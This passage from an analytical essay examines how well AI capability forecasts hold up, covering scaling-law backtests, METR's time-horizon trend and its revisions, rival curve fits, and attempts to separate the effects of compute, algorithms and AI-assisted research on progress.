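Step 5 requires the stronger model's benchmark scores, so someone must already have trained and tested that model. The method can save the expense of running a difficult new test, but it can't predict how an untrained model will perform unless a researcher first predicts the factors from compute, and the relation between compute and the factors differs between families.

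In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) separately objects that the main factor largely stands in for model size and that the method overfits the chosen benchmarks. On another set of leaderboard results, his own model, which allows for measurement error and separates size from ability, predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately. If he is right, the factors can still be useful for prediction, but the labels "reasoning" and "programming" overstate what is known about what they measure.

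### Holding out models or families

A test across families depends heavily on which models the researchers hold out.

| Held out | What the fit still contains | Weakness the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random models | Close relatives, often both weaker and stronger | Overfitting to individual models |
| The strongest models | Smaller or older relatives | A curve with the wrong shape beyond the fitted range |
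| Whole families | Other families that share methods and web text | Reliance on features particular to the fitted families |

Only the last test directly addresses dependence between models. If Llama-2-7B is in the fit, as in Ruan and colleagues' main test, a good prediction for Llama-2-70B may depend on what the two models share, such as their training data. Removing the whole family from the fit eliminates that advantage, but not any advantage from what all the families have in common. Related models can also remain in the fit under other names, since PhyloLM's family trees grouped some models from different organisations together.

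*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) used data from 30 families to predict the scores of a family's larger models from its smaller ones. It assumed that all families gain skills from extra parameters and data at the same rate but start from different levels. It therefore estimated the starting level from the family's smaller models and the rate from the other families. The researchers also removed closely related versions of the tested models from the fit, such as the instruction-tuned versions of base models. On 12 benchmarks, the method's errors were similar to or lower than those of its closest competitor. Because it needs at least one model from a family to estimate the starting level, it is more useful to a developer planning a larger version than to one starting a new family.

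Modelling common skills has not clearly improved the predictions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on models whose families were excluded from the fit. Its method's errors were similar to Sloth's and slightly larger than those of a simple formula based on compute and family.

The strictest of these tests gave the worst results. When Hu and colleagues applied their logistic curves to Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, two families not used in the fit, the errors were about four times as large as for runs that differed only in their random seed. The new families differed from the fitted models in training data, size and architecture, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered most. The test used five Pythia models and one OLMo-Hybrid model, which should be counted as two families rather than six independent cases. The Allen Institute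 for AI built both OLMo-Hybrid and the models used for the fit, so OLMo-Hybrid was not fully independent of them.

### Measuring progress with hints

When every small model scores near zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, however many families the data cover. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the models hints. Truncation shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, while masking shows it the whole solution with some words hidden. Logit mixing combines the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model.

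Showing weak models more of the solution raises their scores smoothly. In Delphi, a series of models trained with increasing compute, scores on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K stayed near zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. When the researchers revealed half the words of each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The small models were therefore improving in ways the ordinary test could not detect.

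The researchers fitted one formula to the results at all levels of help:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, and H is the amount of help. F is a minimum score, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve (L is not the loss here). The coefficients β₁ and β₂ determine how much extra help has the same effect as a given increase in scale. The researchers forecast a larger model's score without help by entering its scale and setting H to zero.

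In 17 of 19 comparisons, the hinted forecast, an average of the truncation and masking forecasts, was closer to the largest model's score than a logistic curve fitted only to ordinary scores. With only two small Qwen2.5 models in the fit, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points. The ordinary curve was a weak baseline in this case, since a guess of zero would have missed by only 12 points. Across all the families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

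The 19 comparisons are far from independent. They come from five combinations of a model family and a benchmark, refitted as the researchers added one model at a time. Three of the five families are generations of Alibaba's Qwen. If the two methods were equally good, 17 or more wins in 19 independent comparisons would happen about once in 2,700 tries, while five wins in five would happen once in 32. The researchers also chose combinations in which some models scored zero and others did not, where hints should help most.

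Logit mixing gave the longest successful extrapolation. Using Delphi models trained with no more than 10²⁰ operations, it forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. The ordinary curve missed by 13 points. This accuracy depended on training several models with different random seeds at most of the scales. With only the original seed at each scale, the average error across all the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Logit mixing forecast poorly on the other families, where the stronger partner was a model from the same family.

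Hints also require a correct worked solution to each problem or a suitable stronger model, and both are hard to find for tasks beyond current abilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted separate coefficients to each family and used its smaller members to predict its largest. Their results therefore support extrapolation within a family, but don't show whether a curve fitted to Qwen models would predict the scores of Gemma models.

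## Testing capability trends over time

A capability trend takes only a date as its input, unlike a scaling law. Extending the trend forecasts what the best models will be able to do in a given month, regardless of who builds them or how. METR's time-horizon trend suits a backtest well because METR published its early estimates and kept measuring new models.

### How METR fits the trend

METR's trend line covers only the models that were the best available when they came out:

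log₂ h = a + d/T

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date in days, and a sets the height of the line. T is the doubling time, since log₂ h rises by one every T days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days.

The regression treats each horizon as an exact measurement, so METR has to estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap. The suite has about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks. Each round draws families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and repeats the fit. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. For models up to November 2025, the estimated doubling time was 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days.

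This procedure accounts for similarities among tasks but not among models, because METR never resamples the models. The interval shows how much the estimated doubling time might have differed if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for the possibility that developers could have discovered how to train reasoning models a year later.

### What the intervals leave out

The calculation also treats task lengths as exact. For most tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

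An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts all the time horizons but not the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, which would make METR's times for those tasks too short and might change the doubling time.

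Errors that grow with task length distort trends more, especially short ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling every 97 days. If METR's task lengths are right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for 12-hour tasks, the later horizon would be 6 hours and the doubling time 134 days. For a trend starting with GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, the same correction raises the doubling time only from 138 to 159 days. One of the original study's main authors acknowledges this problem in a note for METR. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

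The bootstrap also assumes that the success curve is S-shaped. That curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. When METR predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the most accurate version used the same slope for all models.

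### Changes to the tasks and the calculation

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of those 31 have measured human times. METR also moved to different testing software, which had a relatively small effect.

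The new suite steepened the trend because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore dropped from 165 days to 131. METR notes that 131 is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weaker support than it appears, because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give and the two suites share most of their tasks.

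On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted success curves. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow and recent horizons up to 20% too long. Aigazine reported METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

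METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes a harder evaluation suite that includes much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a work week and that the trend has a doubling time of 3.6 months.

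### A backtest from February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, shortly before METR published its trend. From its horizon of 60 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days gives these predictions:

| Model | Release | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | 95% interval | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 | 2.1 |
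| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 190 minutes | 719 minutes | about 320 to 3,960 | 3.8 |

The trend was too slow. Its line would not have reached 719 minutes until March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6 came out.

The change of task suite doesn't explain why the prediction was too low. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, which gives a prediction of 140 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR measured 289. The starting point also matters little. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives a prediction of about 190 minutes for February 2026 with the old estimate of GPT-4's horizon, and 120 with the new one.

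The choice of tasks and the noise in their lengths matter more. Five long research-engineering tasks, all public, account for much of Opus 4.6's lead. Without the public tasks, its horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's rough correction for noisy task lengths gives 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. The lowest of these figures is still 1.7 times the prediction.

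The intervals are wide enough to leave some doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the prediction for February 2026 could be anywhere from about 100 to 340 minutes, and the top of that range just overlaps the interval for Opus 4.6. However, the two models took largely the same tasks, so their errors partly cancel, and the ratio between their results is more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

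The two misses are also closely related, since Anthropic released both models within three months of each other. GPT-6 Astra comes from a different developer. The old trend line gives about 6.4 hours for September 2026, roughly a sixth of a 40-hour week.

A forecast from a separate time-horizon trend was also too low. *Think Fast* measured how well models do without chain of thought, the written reasoning they normally produce before an answer. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that time horizons without chain of thought could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, more than a year before that date. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. It also concerns one of the same models as the earlier trend, so it extends the test to a different kind of task within the same history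 of AI.

### The fitting window

A forecaster who doubts the long-run slope can fit the line only to recent models. METR has published doubling times for three windows. The table uses each doubling time to extrapolate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon | Prediction for September 2026 |
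|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | February 2028 | 25 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | 62 hours |

All three lines start from the same model and assume exponential growth, but their dates for a month-long horizon differ by 13 months. Shorter windows respond sooner to a real change, but their slopes are less certain. If models come out at a steady rate and their errors are independent, the slope's standard error is proportional to 1/W^1.5, where W is the window's length, so cutting the window from seven years to two makes it about 6.5 times larger. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle window and none for the shortest.

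GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon is closest to the middle prediction, but a factor of two in either direction would cover all three. METR also measured Astra on a different task suite from the one used for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January update, described recent growth as tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, which matches the 3.6 months Faisal reports for November, so growth had not yet slowed.

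METR's defence of its results, a note written about nine months after the original study and before Opus 4.6, relies on the long-run trend. Its author stands by the slope of one doubling every six or seven months and by its extrapolation to a 167-hour time horizon in 2030, but he doesn't defend the exact horizon of any model. METR had estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

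The later measurements support his claim of steady growth over several orders of magnitude. His date has held up less well, since even the slowest trend in the table now reaches 167 hours in February 2028.

### Four curves that fit equally well

All these lines assume that the doubling time is constant. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 results, tried four models of how ability grows over time. In the linear model, ability rises at a constant rate and horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic model lets growth speed up, the power law lets it speed up or slow down, and the saturating model has a ceiling.

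The re-analysis estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, and allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. It compared the curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The four scores were nearly the same, but the forecasts were not:

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% range) | 125-year horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
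| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

These dates are not directly comparable with those in the previous table. The re-analysis seems to count a month as about 730 hours, day and night, whereas METR counts 167 working hours.

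The near-tie is unsurprising because the test leaves out individual results but keeps others from the same model and period in the fit, which makes it a test of interpolation. To separate the curves, a researcher would have to leave out the latest models, and there are too few of them for a convincing test.

In the comments on the post, a METR staff member replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. He expected the linear model and a slightly accelerating power law to do best. The author then added the older AI models, and the four scores were even closer together. All of the smooth curves fit poorly around a visible bend in mid-2024.

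They also disagreed about the 80% horizon. The author first argued that METR's figures were about ten times too long because they described tasks of typical difficulty. Among tasks of the same length, unusually hard ones lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's staff replied that they fit their curve to all tasks of each length, including the hard ones, and the author withdrew the claim about METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks without human times, because the re-analysis had treated the noise in those tasks' lengths as real variation in difficulty. The dispute affects the level of the horizons much more than their growth, and it changed the author's forecasts by only about a year or two.

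### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ is the speed of growth, and δ₂ sets the timing. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows from then on. Ge and colleagues put this point at 6 June 2025.

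METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a reason to distrust sigmoid fits of the form γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where γ is the ceiling. Long before the inflection point, σ(x) is almost equal to e^x, so the curve is approximately γe^δ₂ × e^(δ₁d). The data therefore determine the product γe^δ₂ but not γ and δ₂ separately. A high ceiling reached late gives nearly the same early curve as a low ceiling reached early, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

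Ge and colleagues found an early inflection point partly because they measured errors in minutes, whereas METR measures them on a logarithmic scale. Their curve misses the horizons by about five minutes on average. That is a small error for GPT-5, but about a hundred times the horizon of GPT-2, which was three seconds at most. Measuring in minutes therefore gives the latest few models nearly all the influence on the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits cannot be compared fairly and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

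Later models provide a better test. On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the curve's inflection point must be at roughly 100 minutes and its ceiling at about 200. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, although its interval started at 110. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes on the newer suite. Raising the ceiling by 55%, the most that any model gained from the change of suite, still leaves it just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

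Their second model treats a system's ability as the product of two components, one for the base model and one for trained reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The base component, b, and the reasoning component, r, are both sigmoids. The base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the fit puts the reasoning component's inflection point in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so results from before July 2026 can't favor one over the other.

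METR's curve would have been at roughly six hours by that July. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the two components together could raise the horizon less than fourfold, to a limit of about 24 hours. If the secondary report of METR's new estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a work week, well above that limit.

These results count against the two fitted curves but not the general idea. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from the last. They also say that further breakthroughs could keep growth going. Anyone who adds another sigmoid after each failed forecast can always explain the past, so a fair test requires fixing the number of components in advance. In the simplest version of their theorem, with equal and evenly spaced components, growth slows each time one levels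 off, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter.

### Testing for a change of slope

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* makes the opposite claim. Using data to December 2025, it found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. This was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

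A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight one. If an analyst picks the date where the bend looks sharpest on the chart and then runs an ordinary significance test, they have in effect tried many dates and reported the best one. With ten independent tries at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

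Researchers can correct for the search by including it in the test:

1. Fit a straight line to the record scores and note its squared error.
2. Fit a bent line with the bend at each possible date in turn, leaving out dates near either end. Note the largest improvement over the straight line.
3. Simulate many histories in which the slope never changes but the scores scatter around the line as the real ones do.
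4. Repeat the whole search on each simulated history.
5. Count how often a simulated history gives an improvement as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of them, the bend is unlikely to be a product of the search.

The third step is the hardest because the simulated errors have to be correlated. A new method that improves every model for a year can look like a change in the trend's slope. There are too few record-setting models to estimate that correlation well.

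Another option is to choose the date for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The best option is to fix both lines and wait for new models. Epoch AI's later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both are much closer to 15 than to 8. Epoch AI's estimate uses some of the same data as the original finding, but most of OpenAI's period is new. This is good evidence that the faster pace lasted, though it doesn't show that the change came in April 2024 or that it was sudden.

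A more recent claim is that the trend bent again in October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had since improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a similar index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of improvement before and after it.

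A jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. After six months, a one-off jump of 7 points gives a total gain of 14.5 points, and a doubled slope gives 15. After a year the gains are 22 and 30, which are much easier to tell apart.

Saying that progress is a certain percentage faster also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this isn't true of any measure of AI capability. Scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130 rise in equal steps and their squares rise in growing steps, but both sets rank the models in the same order. Time horizons have a similar problem, because much of the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely increases with task length. If difficulty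 is the better scale, METR's chart exaggerates progress in those two years and understates how much it sped up afterwards. A backtest is less exposed to this objection, because a forecast of 190 minutes is too low for a result of 719 however much progress a minute represents.

### Running out of tasks

Most of these disputes concern the newest models, which METR's 2026 suite measures worst. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

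A large difference in horizon becomes a small difference in tasks solved. Suppose two models have horizons of 20 and 40 hours and a success curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling. They would succeed on 65% and 77% of ten-hour tasks. If all 31 long tasks took ten hours, the first model would solve about 20 and the second about 24, so a difference of only four tasks would separate a model from one with twice its horizon. Luck in which tasks suit a model can easily change its total by two or three.

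Repeated attempts at the same task don't help much, because they mostly give the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The three lines fitted to different windows predicted horizons of 25, 36 and 62 hours by September 2026. All three are above the old suite's 16-hour limit, so it could not have shown which was right. A nearly exhausted suite can also mislead in either direction. Scores stop rising once a model has solved almost every task, which looks like a plateau, while a slightly shallower success curve can add hours to the estimated horizon.

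The November 2026 suite raises the limit with longer tasks and adds more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these broaden the evidence but are harder to place on a scale of human working time.

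Longer tasks also take more work to time. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing 30 tasks of 167 hours each would take roughly ten years of full-time professional work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon would last about seven months before the best models reach its limit.

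## Separating the causes behind a trend

AI models improve because of what developers change. Over the years that a capability trend covers, developers used more compute, spent more money, gathered more data, hired more researchers and found better algorithms, all at once. Several explanations of the trend therefore fit the data equally well, and we can't tell from the data which one is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A forecaster can ignore it while every cause keeps growing at its old rate, but once one slows, the explanations lead to different forecasts.

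### Two explanations of one past

Suppose a capability index has risen by 15 points a year while training compute has quadrupled every year, which is two doublings. Suppose also that progress has only two sources:

annual gain = a × n + b

Here n is the number of times compute doubles each year, a is the number of points each doubling adds, and b is the number of points better algorithms would add each year if compute stayed constant. With n = 2, any values that satisfy 2a + b = 15 fit the past data exactly. A compute-heavy explanation might have a = 5 and b = 5, while an algorithm-heavy one might have a = 2 and b = 11.

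If compute growth halves to one doubling a year, the compute-heavy explanation predicts a gain of 10 points a year and the algorithm-heavy explanation predicts 13. After three years, the index would be up 30 points under the first and 39 under the second, compared with 45 if the old trend had continued.

Adding more leading models to the chart does little to separate the effect of compute from that of release date, because newer leading models nearly always use more compute. If r is the correlation between release date and the logarithm of compute, the variance of the estimated effect of compute is multiplied by 1/(1 − r²), which is about ten when r is 0.95. Small and large models from the same year are more useful because they vary in compute at nearly the same date. But developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so compute may not be the only cause of the difference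 in their performance.

The equation also treats b as a constant, although researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute. If the pace of discovery depends on how fast compute grows, halving that growth could cut the total gain to 7.5 points a year, whatever the values of a and b. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions a paper, with a METR co-author, in which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates since 2019, they conclude that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute.

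### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If last year's methods need 100 units of compute for a certain score and this year's need 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. In the example above, b/a is the number of compute doublings that a year of better algorithms replaces, so the yearly gain in efficiency is 2^(b/a). All four rows of the table fit the same past of 15 points a year:

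| Points per doubling of compute (a) | Points a year from algorithms (b) | Yearly gain in efficiency | Points a year if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2× | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.4× | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 8× | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 45× | 13 |

Uncertainty by a factor of 2.5 in the effect of compute becomes uncertainty by a factor of more than 20 in efficiency. Published estimates differ about as widely, though they also measure different things.

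A 2024 study led by Anson Ho analyzed more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023, measuring loss on two standard text collections. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3× a year. The uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3× to 1.8×. The estimate covers only how well models predict text, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

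Ho and colleagues later estimated algorithmic progress from the capability scores behind Epoch AI's index, which also reflect training after the main run. They describe these estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at about 6× a year, but its range of 1 to 50 rules out very little, since 1 would mean no algorithmic progress.

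That month the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16× to 60×. Its estimate is for catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after someone has reached it. Later developers know that the capability is reachable, can copy published methods and may train on the leader's outputs. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than necessary. A 60× fall in the compute needed to catch up therefore doesn't mean that the leading developer gets 60 times as much out of its next training run.

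### Retraining old methods and removing new ones

Training models with old and new methods side by side is a more direct way to separate the effects of algorithms and compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this in 2025, starting from an estimate that algorithms had raised training efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed, which is called ablation. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the rest added less than another tenfold gain.

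They found most of the missing gain by retraining LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, at several scales. The loss of LSTMs fell more slowly with compute than that of transformers, so the transformers' advantage in compute efficiency grew with scale. If loss falls as C^−0.05 with the old design and as C^−0.06 with the new one, each tenfold increase in the new design's compute multiplies its advantage by 1.6. A twofold advantage at a small scale becomes about 32-fold with a million times the compute.

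With such gains included, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for 6,930 of the 22,000. Most of that depends on extrapolating from small experiments to the scale of leading models, which refits of the Hoffmann formula have shown to be risky. The finding also conflicts with the older result of Hestness and colleagues that better architectures barely change the exponent. If the finding is right, no fixed share of past progress can be credited to algorithms, because the same invention helps far more with the compute of 2023 than with that of 2012.

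Retraining can be unfair to the old method. Engineers have spent years adapting chips, software and training settings to transformers, and an LSTM would need similar work to perform as well as it could. On the other hand, an LSTM trained on today's cleaned data with today's optimiser performs better than any LSTM a developer could have trained in 2012.

Ablating innovations one at a time underestimates their combined effect when they overlap. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute with neither of two innovations, 50 with either one alone, and 40 with both. Removing one from the full recipe raises the compute needed from 40 to 50, a factor of 1.25. Multiplying the factors for the two innovations gives 1.56, but together they reduce compute by a factor of 2.5. When two innovations work only as a pair, ablation overestimates their combined effect, because removing either one eliminates the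 whole gain and the analyst counts it twice.

### Natural experiments

Nobody can afford to retrain all the leading models, but outside events sometimes change one cause for some developers and not others. Economists call these natural experiments. The US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, look like a good one. If Chinese developers kept pace with much less compute, algorithms would seem to matter more.

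However, the restrictions did not cleanly reduce compute. Chinese companies had stockpiles, could rent computers abroad, and bought chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Chinese companies could also read American research and train on the outputs of American models, so their progress depended partly on compute that others had paid for. DeepSeek's published training cost excludes that compute and even the company's own earlier experiments. Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese companies to work harder on efficiency. The gap between American and Chinese models at any one time is therefore hard to interpret. A gap that widened steadily as the restrictions tightened would be better evidence that compute matters.

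Changes in training method can be dated more precisely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted unseen data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. But this method also gave them a new way to use compute, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer.

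How long the faster pace can last depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget. Suppose it starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows a hundredfold in a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share is then 25%, so the same growth is impossible in the second year. If the gain came from the method itself rather than from the growth in its compute, progress need not slow at that point. To separate these two explanations, a developer could apply reinforcement learning to an older base model and hold total compute fixed.

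The training pauses of 2026 are too small to be informative. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported pausing reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August. Even if a two-week pause stopped all progress, it would set back an index that rises 15 points a year by only about 0.6 points. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the earlier trend and Claude Mythos Preview almost 6, so the normal scatter would hide the effect. Researchers could also keep working on methods during a pause. The developers paused because their newest models had caused concern, so a pause tends to follow unusually fast progress, and a return to the normal pace could look like an effect of the pause.

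### AI as a cause of its own progress

AI capability may itself be one of the causes, if AI systems help develop their successors. The slope of the trend then changes as capability rises. For example, if every 15 points on the index makes research 20% faster, a gain of 15 points one year is followed by a gain of 18 the next, and later gains are larger still. A budget that grew faster and faster could produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the curve's shape alone that AI is responsible.

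Measures of researchers' output are hard to convert into speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold figure implies that coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the claim that Claude Mythos had made staff four times as productive. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would gain as much from employees who did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast as it does from having AI, which the article considers very unlikely.

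Even faster researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. A common simplification is:

speed of research = L^β × K^(1−β)

L is the amount of research work done by people and AI, and K is the compute available for experiments, both relative to a starting level of 1. If β is 0.5, quadrupling L only doubles the speed of research.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on this cause. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

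According to the extracts that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code volume and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

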